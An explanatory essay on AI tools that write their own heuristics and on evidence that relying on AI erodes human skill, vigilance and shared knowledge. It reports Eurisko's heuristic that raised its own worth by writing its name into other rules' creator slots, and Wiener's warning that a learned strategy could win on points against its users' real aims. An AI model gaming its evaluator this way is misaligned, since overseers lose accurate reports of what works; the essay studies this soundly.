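# Letting AI tools develop their own heuristics, and the risk that people stop understanding the methods they use

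## What does it mean to let a tool develop its own heuristics?

A heuristic is a rule that finds good answers to a hard problem with little computation, but does not guarantee the best ones. Schedulers use heuristics to decide which machine in a data centre runs the next job, compilers (the programs that turn source code into instructions for a processor) use them to arrange those instructions, and chip designers use them to lay out circuits. For most of the history of computing, engineers worked out heuristics by hand. In automated heuristic design, a program produces them instead. That program is now usually a language model inside a search loop. The model proposes a rule, a second program called the evaluator scores it, and the model uses the best rules so far to make its next attempt.

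Some people worry that when an AI tool develops its own heuristics, its users may accept rules they have not thought through. They may then be unable to foresee where the rules will fail, to check them or to replace them.

### Packing bins

Online bin packing is a convenient small example. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) describes the task as packing items of various sizes into as few bins as possible, where all bins have the same capacity. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and the packer must place each one immediately, without seeing what comes next. Assigning jobs to the machines of a computing cluster is a problem of this kind. No rule can get it right every time, because the best place for an item depends on items that have not yet arrived.

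Two of the most widely used heuristics are simple. FirstFit puts an item in the first bin that has room for it. BestFit puts it in the bin where it will leave the least room. Both open a new bin only when the item fits in no open bin. Suppose each bin holds 10 and the items are 5, 7, 3 and 5, in that order.

| Item | FirstFit | BestFit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | bin 1 (5 left) | bin 1 (5 left) |
| 7 | bin 2 (3 left) | bin 2 (3 left) |
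| 3 | bin 1 (2 left) | bin 2 (0 left) |
| 5 | bin 3 (5 left) | bin 1 (0 left) |

The two rules first differ on the third item, which has size 3. FirstFit puts it beside the first 5, which leaves gaps of 2 and 3, so the last item, another 5, needs a third bin. BestFit puts the 3 in the other bin, where it fills the gap exactly, and the last item then fits beside the first 5. BestFit therefore uses two bins, the fewest possible, since the items add up to 20 and each bin holds 10.

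BestFit can also do worse than FirstFit. Take the items 5, 7, 2, 3 and 3, which again add up to 20. BestFit puts the 2 in the bin with the 7, which leaves one unit of unusable space, and it ends up needing three bins. FirstFit puts the 2 in the bin with the 5 and fills two bins exactly.

Programmers often write such rules as a priority function, a formula that gives every bin a score, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. For an item of size *s* and bin number *i* with room *r* (at least *s*), BestFit uses the score −(*r* − *s*) and FirstFit uses −*i*. A person or machine can create a new heuristic by changing only this formula and leaving the rest of the packing program as it is.

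### How much of the design the tool takes over

In the most limited case, the tool selects or tunes rules that people wrote. Computer scientists call this hyper-heuristics. A tool might run FirstFit, BestFit and WorstFit (which uses the bin that leaves the most room) on last month's jobs and keep whichever rule needed the fewest bins. In an early example of tuning, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned how much weight to give to various features of a position. According to his paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, the program started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features. Samuel did not know the right weights for these features, or even whether each one counted for or against a player. After eight or ten hours of play, the program could beat him.

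A tool has more freedom when it writes a new rule as code. Genetic programming, which evolves formulas through mutation and recombination, did this before language models, though Herrmann and Pallez point out that it typically worked with building blocks that human experts had defined. A language model can use nearly anything the programming language allows. FunSearch, a 2023 system that paired a language model with an evaluator, wrote new priority functions for bin packing this way.

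In the most extreme case, there is no written rule. A neural network that learned to pack bins would take in the item's size and the room in each bin and return a choice, and its method would exist only in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) explains why even developers lose track of such a method. Training settles part of the program without anyone necessarily overseeing it. Afterwards, nobody may be able to tell which parts of the result come from people's instructions, which follow logically from those instructions, and which come from statistical patterns in the data.

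In each of these arrangements, people still choose the evaluator, whether it counts bins, games won or correct predictions, but they leave the tool to find a way to score well. The result may be a familiar rule with new settings, a page of unfamiliar code or a file of numbers. This range is not a scale of understanding, because people may be baffled by code they can read and may have excellent grounds for relying on a file of numbers.

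### Readable, verified, understood

A method is *readable* if a trained person can follow it line by line, as with short code. It is *verified* if it has passed checks such as tests, replication or a formal proof, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. It is *understood* if someone can predict where it works and where it fails, and can explain why. For example, a person who understands BestFit can devise the sequence 5, 7, 2, 3, 3 to make it fail. Herrmann and Pallez apply a similar standard to what they call a scientifically interesting idea. It must give insight into why a method works and make sense apart from the code, and it should be able to guide the design of methods for other settings.

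A method can have one of these properties and lack the others. Herrmann and Pallez found that the bin-packing rules language models had evolved were human-readable but "largely opaque even to domain experts". A method can also be verified without being understood. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) point out that people can have good reason to trust a scientific instrument, such as a microscope, without knowing how it works. They extend the point to machine learning in astronomy, arguing that a method is reliable under conditions that its users can specify if it gives the right output consistently enough under those conditions. But they say astronomers should rely on such a method only where other methods provide independent checks on its results.

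Software engineers often understand a method without having verified the program that implements it. An engineer may know BestFit thoroughly but never have tested an implementation, and one wrong sign in the formula above would turn BestFit into WorstFit. Understanding a method also doesn't require readable code. Few people could follow BestFit line by line once a compiler has turned it into machine code, but everything the engineer knows about the rule's weak spots still holds.

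A method is *opaque* when the people who use or oversee it do not understand it, even if they can inspect it. Doboszewski and Elder recount that Paul Humphreys introduced the idea to philosophy in 2004 to describe computer simulations, where a calculation has more steps than a person can inspect. In 2018, Eric Winsberg applied it to climate models, in cases where modellers do not fully know which features account for a model's successes and failures. Winsberg's usage suits heuristics better, because eight lines of code have few steps to inspect, yet no one may know why they work.

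The source of the opacity also matters. Jenna Burrell, whose 2016 analysis both papers take up, distinguished between opacity caused by secrecy, by technical illiteracy and by complexity. COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Its documentation indicates that the model is not too complex to follow, so disclosure would solve the problem. Code that a judge can't read may be clear to a programmer, in which case the judge needs training or a programmer's help. Neither disclosure nor expertise is enough when a method is too complex for anyone to follow.

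Wood and Rebera also point out that if developers retrain a model every few weeks, a new version may replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it. They make a stronger claim too, that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle, so that no human may be in a position to understand core parts of them. Not all of their reasons support permanent opacity. One is that the relevant mathematics or natural laws may not be known yet, which could change. Interpretability researchers, who examine the internal activity of trained networks to find out what methods the networks use, assume that some of this opacity is temporary.

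### The concern as a chain of claims

With these terms the worry comes apart into four claims, each leaning on the one before:

1. People avoid effortful reasoning and hand it over to tools when they can.
2. The tools then make rules of their own, beyond the rules that people gave them.
3. People do not understand those rules.
4. Errors therefore go unseen, while people's ability to check declines.

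These claims are less closely connected than the chain suggests. Laziness and opacity can occur separately. A team that reasons as hard as it can may still end up with a rule too complex for anyone to follow, while someone who uses BestFit without thinking is relying on a rule that other people understand very well. The third claim also depends on who "people" refers to. If the user does not understand the rule but a specialist colleague does, the organisation has a communication problem. If nobody does, it has what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls intellectual debt, which builds up when people use answers before anyone can explain them. Tests can catch some errors even when understanding is missing, so the last claim is strongest where no one can explain the rule and the tests do not cover the case that goes wrong.

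### Wiener and Samuel

The argument is older than language models. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, made much of it in a lecture to a scientific audience in Chicago in December 1959. Automation was spreading fast at the time. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004). Wiener turned the lecture into an article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), in which he rejected the common assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore stay under their control.

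Wiener's evidence was the checkers-playing machine. The simplest game-playing program, he explained, rates each move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces won or lost and their mobility. A learning program also reviews the record of past games, calculates which weights would have best fitted the wins, and plays on with those. After 10 to 20 hours, such programs could beat the people who had programmed them, and Wiener took this to mean that they had escaped from completely effective control. The designer and operator no longer had an "effective understanding" of many of the stages by which the machine reached its conclusions.

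Wiener allowed that people might in principle understand any machine they made, sooner or later. But he objected that "later" could come long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no signal from them tells him what position he is in. Similarly, an operator may have an off switch but be unable to tell when to use it. Wiener therefore argued that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they want. For example, if a machine learned nuclear strategy from war games whose rules for victory did not match the country's real wishes, it might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

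One passage in the article is in some tension with this. Wiener noted that the checkers programs played the endgame clumsily because they used the same strategy throughout, and a weighting that suits a crowded board fits less well when the board is nearly empty. So an outsider could understand at least one failure of a learned rule well enough to propose a remedy, a separate strategy for the endgame. This was the mildest form of delegation, since the program had only adjusted weights on features that a person had listed.

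Samuel, whose program had supplied the example, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the odd malfunction, he says, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions the machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

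Samuel and Wiener were largely answering different questions. Samuel's reply concerns where a machine's purposes come from, and he has a good case there, since his program tried to win at checkers because he had set it to. Wiener was concerned with foresight, and a programmer can be the source of every rule in a program without being able to predict what the rules will lead to. Samuel's own work supports Wiener's point. He had the machine search for the weights because he did not know them, and the resulting program played better than he did.

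Samuel still disagreed with Wiener in 1981. In draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani (Samuel, 1981), he describes the later Wiener as having "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and calls his fears largely unjustified. He also complains that people who follow Wiener blame the computer for man's failings. On that last point the two men were closer than Samuel allowed. In a 1964 interview in *U.S. News & World Report*, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener was asked whether computers might get the upper hand. He replied that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", and that if machines ever learned more than people, it would be because people had stopped learning. He thought, without giving a source, that only 10 per cent of the computers in use were being used intelligently, and that many of the rest served to buy intelligence that was not there.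 He said that automation, too, was most definitely used unintelligently at times, but that examples were not his field.

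## Do people who rely on AI tools reason less and lose skill?

Wiener's remark about "intellectual laziness" was a claim about people that researchers can test. People who rely on a tool might lose the *skill* to do the task without it. They might lose *vigilance*, the attention that lets a person notice when the tool is wrong. Or they might never gain an *understanding* of the method the tool uses. A person can lack one of these and still have the others. For example, a doctor with decades of skill may miss a growth because she is not looking carefully enough, and a good programmer may be unable to explain how one piece of software works.

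### The dislike of mental effort

Psychologists have long assumed that people avoid effort. In 1943 Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", which states that an animal gradually learns to prefer the easier of two ways to the same reward. But experimenters have mostly watched what people choose and seldom asked them how effort feels. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) pooled 170 studies that did ask. The studies covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people in 29 countries, including health care workers, soldiers and students. All used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding they found a task.

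David and colleagues found that tasks that took more mental effort also produced more negative feelings. They tested whether 15 features of the tasks and participants changed this, and only region did. Effort felt somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America. A university education made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that mental effort is inherently unpleasant.

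In *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, a published reply, Grund, Roelle and Schmid call that conclusion premature. They report a strong association between the questionnaire's items for mental effort and frustration (coefficient 0.85, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). But the association comes from comparing different tasks. People fail more often at hard tasks, and failure is frustrating even when the thinking itself is not.

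David and colleagues also discuss evidence that people sometimes choose mental effort. Millions of people play chess, and some people score high on "need for cognition", a measure of how far a person seeks out and enjoys hard thinking. People also work hard at a mental task when success seems possible and the reward is worth it. The review therefore supports a modest version of the first claim in the chain, that people have a standing motive to hand over their thinking but a good enough reason can outweigh it. The review does not show whether they hand over too much, since it is often sensible to leave a task to a tool that does it well.

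### Bainbridge's argument

People can also lose skill without being lazy. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants. She argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operators rather than remove them.

Her argument starts from the usual division of labour, in which engineers automate the routine running of the plant and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then mostly monitors the system and occasionally has to take over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and it requires a feel for the process that operators used to gain by running it every day. Now that the machine does that daily work, they get little practice. The irony is that a more advanced control system can make the operator's contribution more important.

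The same could happen in a data centre. Operators who assign jobs to machines by hand learn which jobs interfere with each other. After the company installs an automatic scheduler, they see only the jobs it could not place. They can still use what they learned before, but people hired later lack that experience.

In the plants Bainbridge described, engineers kept up their skills because they still designed the control system. When an AI tool writes the scheduler's rules, the engineers are in much the same position as the operators. They get little practice in designing rules, but the company will need those engineers when a rule fails.

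### Accepting wrong answers

Bainbridge's operator has to notice that something has gone wrong before taking over. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested whether people notice when an AI assistant gives them a wrong answer. They distinguish cognitive offloading, where a person deliberately hands a task to a tool such as a calculator, from what they call cognitive surrender, where the person adopts the tool's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny.

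The researchers used seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some questions, chosen at random. On the others, it gave the obvious wrong answer with a short, confident explanation. GPT-4o is an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers dictated its answers.

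In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a laboratory, 238 of them with the chatbot. The people with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for people without the chatbot. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

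A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. People with the time limit who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71.3 per cent of questions correctly when the chatbot was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. In the third experiment, with 450 people, about half the participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the first and third experiments, including answers from people who had access to the chatbot but chose not to use it.

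| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Pay and feedback made people more careful, though they still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. They rejected 42.3 per cent of these answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without pay and feedback.

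The figure of 80 per cent in the first experiment overstates how gullible people were. Many would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. A better measure of the harm is the drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, or about 14 points, when the chatbot was wrong. Its correct answers raised accuracy by 25 points. So in the second experiment, people with no time limit did somewhat better with the chatbot than without it (51.9 against 46.9 per cent), although it was wrong about half the time. In the third experiment, this advantage disappeared among people who received pay and feedback. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best policy.

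These results concern vigilance. Each participant took the test once, so the experiments could not show whether anyone's reasoning got worse over time. They do show that many people fail to check an answer even when a minute of school arithmetic would be enough. A rule for packing bins or scheduling jobs is much harder to check. The wrong answers had less effect on people who scored higher on need for cognition or on a short test of reasoning ability, and more effect on people who trusted AI more.

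### Endoscopists before and after AI

Evidence about experienced professionals is harder to get. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using an AI tool in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The tool marks suspected growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of a doctor's performance, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

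After the tool arrived, the clinics used it on some days and not on others, at random. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the AI-free days in the three months afterwards. The same 19 doctors did both sets. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

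If AI caused a fall this large, patients were worse off on days when the tool was off. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, counting those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were therefore busier, and their patients may have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. Two clinics that started with high detection rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

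Detection with the tool switched on was 25.3 per cent, also lower than the 28.4 per cent before the tool arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors in them did unusually badly without it. Busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered detection, whether the tool was on or off.

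It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues say that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to have changed anyway over so short a time. The same reasoning makes it less likely that AI eroded those skills in three months. Their explanation is that doctors who are used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they make decisions without it. That would be a loss of vigilance rather than skill, and it fits an earlier experiment they cite, in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

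### Learning a new library

When a tool has developed its own heuristics, the most relevant question is whether people come to understand a method that is new to them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with programmers who had to learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for a slow task to finish.

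The AI company Anthropic says it recruited 52 software engineers for the trial, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio. They had 35 minutes to write two features. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code at any time. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

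The AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the group that coded by hand scored 67 per cent, although a chart in Anthropic's account shows about 65 for the second group. The gap was roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, and was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The people who coded by hand made more errors during the task, and the researchers suspect that they learned from fixing those errors.

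The average hides large differences within the AI group. From screen recordings, the researchers sorted its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix and check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
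| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People in the last three rows learned about as much as those who coded by hand, or more. The seven who asked only about concepts were also faster on average than any group except the four who delegated everything. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the people who asked for explanations may have been keener or better programmers. The groups are also tiny. Engineer's Codex, a software blog, calls the quiz scores in the chart statistically meaningless, noting that the best-scoring group had two members.

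The blog also complains that the quiz left out writing code, where AI helps most, and measured only what people absorbed from a 35-minute tutorial. Leaving out code writing does not matter much for overseeing machine-made heuristics, because a person who checks a rule needs to read code and find faults in it, and the quiz tested both. The complaint about the tutorial is fair. The AI group learned less about one library, but nobody in the trial lost an ability they already had, and the quiz came too soon to show whether the gap would last.

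*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several other trials, which had mixed results. Fan and colleagues gave some of 117 participants ChatGPT for an essay task. Those with ChatGPT wrote better essays but monitored their own work less, and they showed no detectable difference in how much they had learned. The review also describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants, in which AI improved people's immediate results but made them do about 0.42 standard deviations worse afterwards without it. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

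Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised trial with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Here too, people who had used the assistant to explain concepts did best, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In several of these trials, people who asked for explanations or hints learned more than people who asked for finished work. But participants chose what to ask for, so it is not yet known how much of the difference was due to the kind of request.

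### Where the effort goes

People who save effort on one task may spend it on another. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers rated how they worked with and without AI on 26 items. They said that with AI they searched documentation and forums much less, stepped through code with a debugger less, felt less control over the design of their code, and more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. But they said they solved hard problems by themselves, and found and fixed bugs, about as often with AI as they did without it. If their reports are accurate, they still do much of the difficult thinking, but less of the reading and tracing that usually teaches programmers how unfamiliar code works.

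Developers who use AI seem to put some of their effort into supervising it. One developer quoted in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) described the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers with AI assistants often focused more on evaluating and verifying the results. This is some evidence that people who use AI don't simply stop thinking. But Bainbridge worried about this shift from doing to monitoring, and the worry applies here because these developers learned to judge code by writing it, and their successors may write much less.

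Some developers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* said AI helped them learn new languages and concepts faster. They may be right, especially about people who ask for explanations, but people are poor judges of what they have learned. Shaw and Nave's participants grew more confident with a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

The experiments are also short. Shen and Tamkin's participants spent little more than an hour on the study, and even the endoscopy study followed doctors for only three months after the AI tool arrived, whereas Bainbridge's argument is about years of missing practice. Short studies may miss a slow decline, or they may exaggerate a problem that fades as people get used to the tools. Novices are also over-represented, and because they have the most to learn, studying them may make the effect on experienced workers look larger than it is.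 Anthropic notes that in its earlier observational research, AI cut the time for some tasks by 80 per cent, and that people already had the skills for those tasks. AI may speed up work that people know how to do while slowing the learning of new skills.

### When sensible reliance reduces shared knowledge

Even if every user of an AI tool makes better decisions with it, a community of users may end up knowing less. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. Each person in the model has to estimate a fact about the world that is the same for everyone and a fact about their own situation. The closer the estimates are to the truth, the better off the person is. General knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful.

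People who make the effort to learn benefit from knowing more about their own situation, and the same effort adds general knowledge to a common stock that later generations use. Economists call this benefit to others an externality, and people do not count it when they decide how hard to study.

For example, suppose many engineers run computing clusters, and each studies her own jobs to find a good bin-packing rule. She may also learn and share something that holds everywhere, such as that BestFit can leave gaps too small to use. The next engineer then learns more from studying her own jobs, because she knows what to look for. Now suppose an AI tool recommends a good rule for each cluster. Every engineer sensibly studies less, and at first every cluster runs better. But fewer people discover anything general, so the next engineers inherit less knowledge. They learn less from studying as a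 result, and study even less.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how readily people cut back their effort and on how accurate the AI is. If they cut back readily enough, the community can settle into either of two stable states, one with a lot of general knowledge and one with none. The more accurate the AI, the more general knowledge the community must start with to avoid sliding towards none. Past a certain accuracy, every community ends up with none. So in this model, people can be better off in the long run with an AI that is less accurate than the most accurate one available, and sharing human knowledge more effectively always helps.

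People in the model cut back on effort because the AI's advice is good, not because they are lazy or fooled. The harm comes from losing a contribution that nobody rewards them for making. Urging individuals to think harder would not remove the incentive to cut back.

The model shows that collapse is possible under its assumptions, but not that any real profession is close to it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI for help. They also cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia for topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But fewer questions on Stack Overflow would mean little loss of knowledge if most of the missing ones had already been answered there.

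Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model are identical and never overlap. Older people actually work beside younger ones and pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the paper's main results about stability. Experienced staff could slow a decline, but they could prevent one permanently only if some of the people they teach become experts in turn, and Bainbridge thought automation would interrupt that step.

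Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that AI depends on knowledge that people produce, but they relax this assumption in an extension where AI systems generate some of their own data. Some general knowledge then survives even in the collapsed state. Automated heuristic design resembles this case, since a tool with an evaluator can identify which rules work without a person discovering them first. But engineers may not understand those rules, so people may not be able to use the surviving knowledge to check the tool.

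According to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper, the best policy would generally be a temporary moratorium on agentic AI (in this model, AI that gives each person advice for their own situation), followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. That is a drastic policy to base on a model that nobody has fitted to a real profession. In the model, better ways of sharing what people learn would help without making the AI less accurate.

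### Interfaces that keep users thinking

Designers could also change how a tool presents its answers. Budzyń and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing techniques", which make people reason before they accept a recommendation, as a possible protection against lost skill. For example, a tool could ask users for their own answer before showing them its answer. This gives them some of the practice that automation takes away and shows them where they disagree with the tool.

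For a machine-made heuristic, the tool could prompt an engineer to predict which bin the new rule will choose. If she predicts wrongly, she has found a gap in her understanding that she might not have found by reading the rule's code. Predicting every decision would take too long for a scheduler that places thousands of jobs a minute, so an engineer could do this only for a sample of decisions or when reviewing a new rule.

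Related designs have shown encouraging results. In *Beyond Access*, a 2026 study listed by Stanford SCALE, undergraduates learning statistics who received guidance in using AI outscored unguided peers by 16.42 points on a final quiz taken without AI. AI companies already offer modes meant for learning, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode. But people have to choose these modes, and David and colleagues' review gives a reason to expect that many will prefer the finished answer, particularly when a deadline is close.

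Feedback may be easier to build in than extra effort. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rejected twice as many wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and told their results, but the experiment did not test payment and feedback separately. This feedback requires a known right answer. In online bin packing, an engineer can find one afterwards for small cases by working out the fewest bins that would have held all the items, then compare it with the number the rule used.

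## How do AI tools develop heuristics, and what is left to people?

Computer scientists tried to make programs invent their own heuristics long before language models existed. By 1976 Douglas Lenat, then finishing his doctorate at Stanford University, had begun work on Eurisko, a program whose heuristics could modify one another.

### Eurisko and genetic programming

Eurisko grew out of AM, an earlier program of Lenat's that started from set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. The journalist George Johnson recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that AM's results got worse after about 200 discoveries. It defined numbers that were both odd and even, for example, and its share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit arithmetic, and that AM needed new ones.

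Lenat found it harder than he expected to get a program to write heuristics. His earlier program, AM, had made new concepts by changing small pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. He explains in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the later program, that this had worked only because Lisp is closely related to mathematics. When he applied the same kinds of change to heuristics, the results were almost always useless or worse. He therefore devised a language that splits each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, so that a small change usually produced another rule that made sense. One slot held the heuristic's worth, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and another recorded its creator. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as the rest of its knowledge, so it could use them on each other.

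Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game, and the program simulated battles between fleets. After each battle, it compared the two sides and proposed general rules that would have favoured the winning design. Most players at the national tournament in 1981 brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. Eurisko's winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Eurisko won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules.

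Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game and little that would help a real navy. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Each morning Lenat went through the night's results, removed rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he "understood and liked". His understanding was therefore part of the selection process, since a rule that survived the simulated battles could still be removed if it made no sense to him. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won alone.

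Lenat once found a heuristic in Eurisko whose worth kept rising although it did nothing useful. Johnson reports that it looked for new concepts with the highest worth and wrote its own name into the slots that recorded their creators. Eurisko apparently rewarded it for other heuristics' successes. Lenat had also hoped the program would improve the code that controlled it, but he found that its attempts always led to bugs.

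Genetic programming, which recombines parts that people have chosen, gave the tool less freedom. For bin packing, the parts might be the item's size *s*, the room *r* in a bin, and a few arithmetic operations. If the program takes BestFit's formula, −(*r* − *s*), and replaces *r* with *r* × *r* from another formula, it gets −(*r* × *r* − *s*). This differs in form from BestFit's formula but ranks the bins in the same order, because *s* is the same for every bin when an item arrives. The program also can't produce a rule that uses the number of items packed so far unless someone has included that number among the parts.

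### The modern loop

Language models can make sensible changes to ordinary code, which has largely removed the need for a special language like Lenat's. A person still has to supply a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator before the cycle of proposing and scoring can begin.

In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (2025), Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues used their system, PolicySmith, to write rules for caches, which keep copies of data in fast storage. These rules choose what to discard when a cache is full. As with the earlier bin-packing rules, the model writes only a priority function, which scores each object, and the cache discards the object with the lowest score. The model started with two familiar rules as examples, one that discards the object unused for longest and one that discards the object used least often. A checker catches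 code that breaks the stated restrictions or will not compile.

```
people supply: task description, starting rules, checker, evaluator

archive = starting rules and their scores
repeat 20 times:
    examples = the two best rules in the archive
    repeat 25 times:
        rule = language_model(task description, examples)
        if checker(rule) finds an error:
            return the error to the model for correction
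        if the rule now passes:
            add the rule and evaluator(rule) to the archive
output the best rule in the archive
```

Each search produced 500 candidates. The evaluator replayed a recorded week of one machine's storage requests and measured how often the cache lacked the requested object. Eight searches with the small model GPT-4o mini cost about $7 in model fees.

The best rule from the first search gives an object 20 points for each past use. It subtracts a point for every 300 units of time since the last use and another for every 500 bytes of size. It also makes other adjustments, such as subtracting 40 points if the object is not on a list of recent evictions. The researchers had listed the information the rule could use, such as age, size and past evictions. The search determined which of these to use, how to combine them and every number in the formula.

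### From FunSearch to AgentDiscover

Google DeepMind's FunSearch let a language model choose the parts of a function as well as how to combine them. Researchers still wrote the rest of the program and designed the search, which kept separate populations of candidates, known as islands.

With Evolution of Heuristics, the language model also took over combining and altering earlier rules, and it described the idea behind a rule in words as well as writing the code. But the system's designers tightly controlled how the model did this through four fixed types of request, which added to the human-designed parts of the system.

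AlphaEvolve extended the model's freedom from one function to whole programs. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes how the system started from a minimal skeleton of code and redesigned many parts of a procedure for finding matrix multiplication algorithms, including the optimiser, the way the procedure set its initial weights, and the measure of error it tried to reduce. People had previously decided which part of a program to improve and left its contents to the model, but now they could leave much of the program's structure to it as well. A database with a fixed evolutionary algorithm still chose which earlier programs the model would see.

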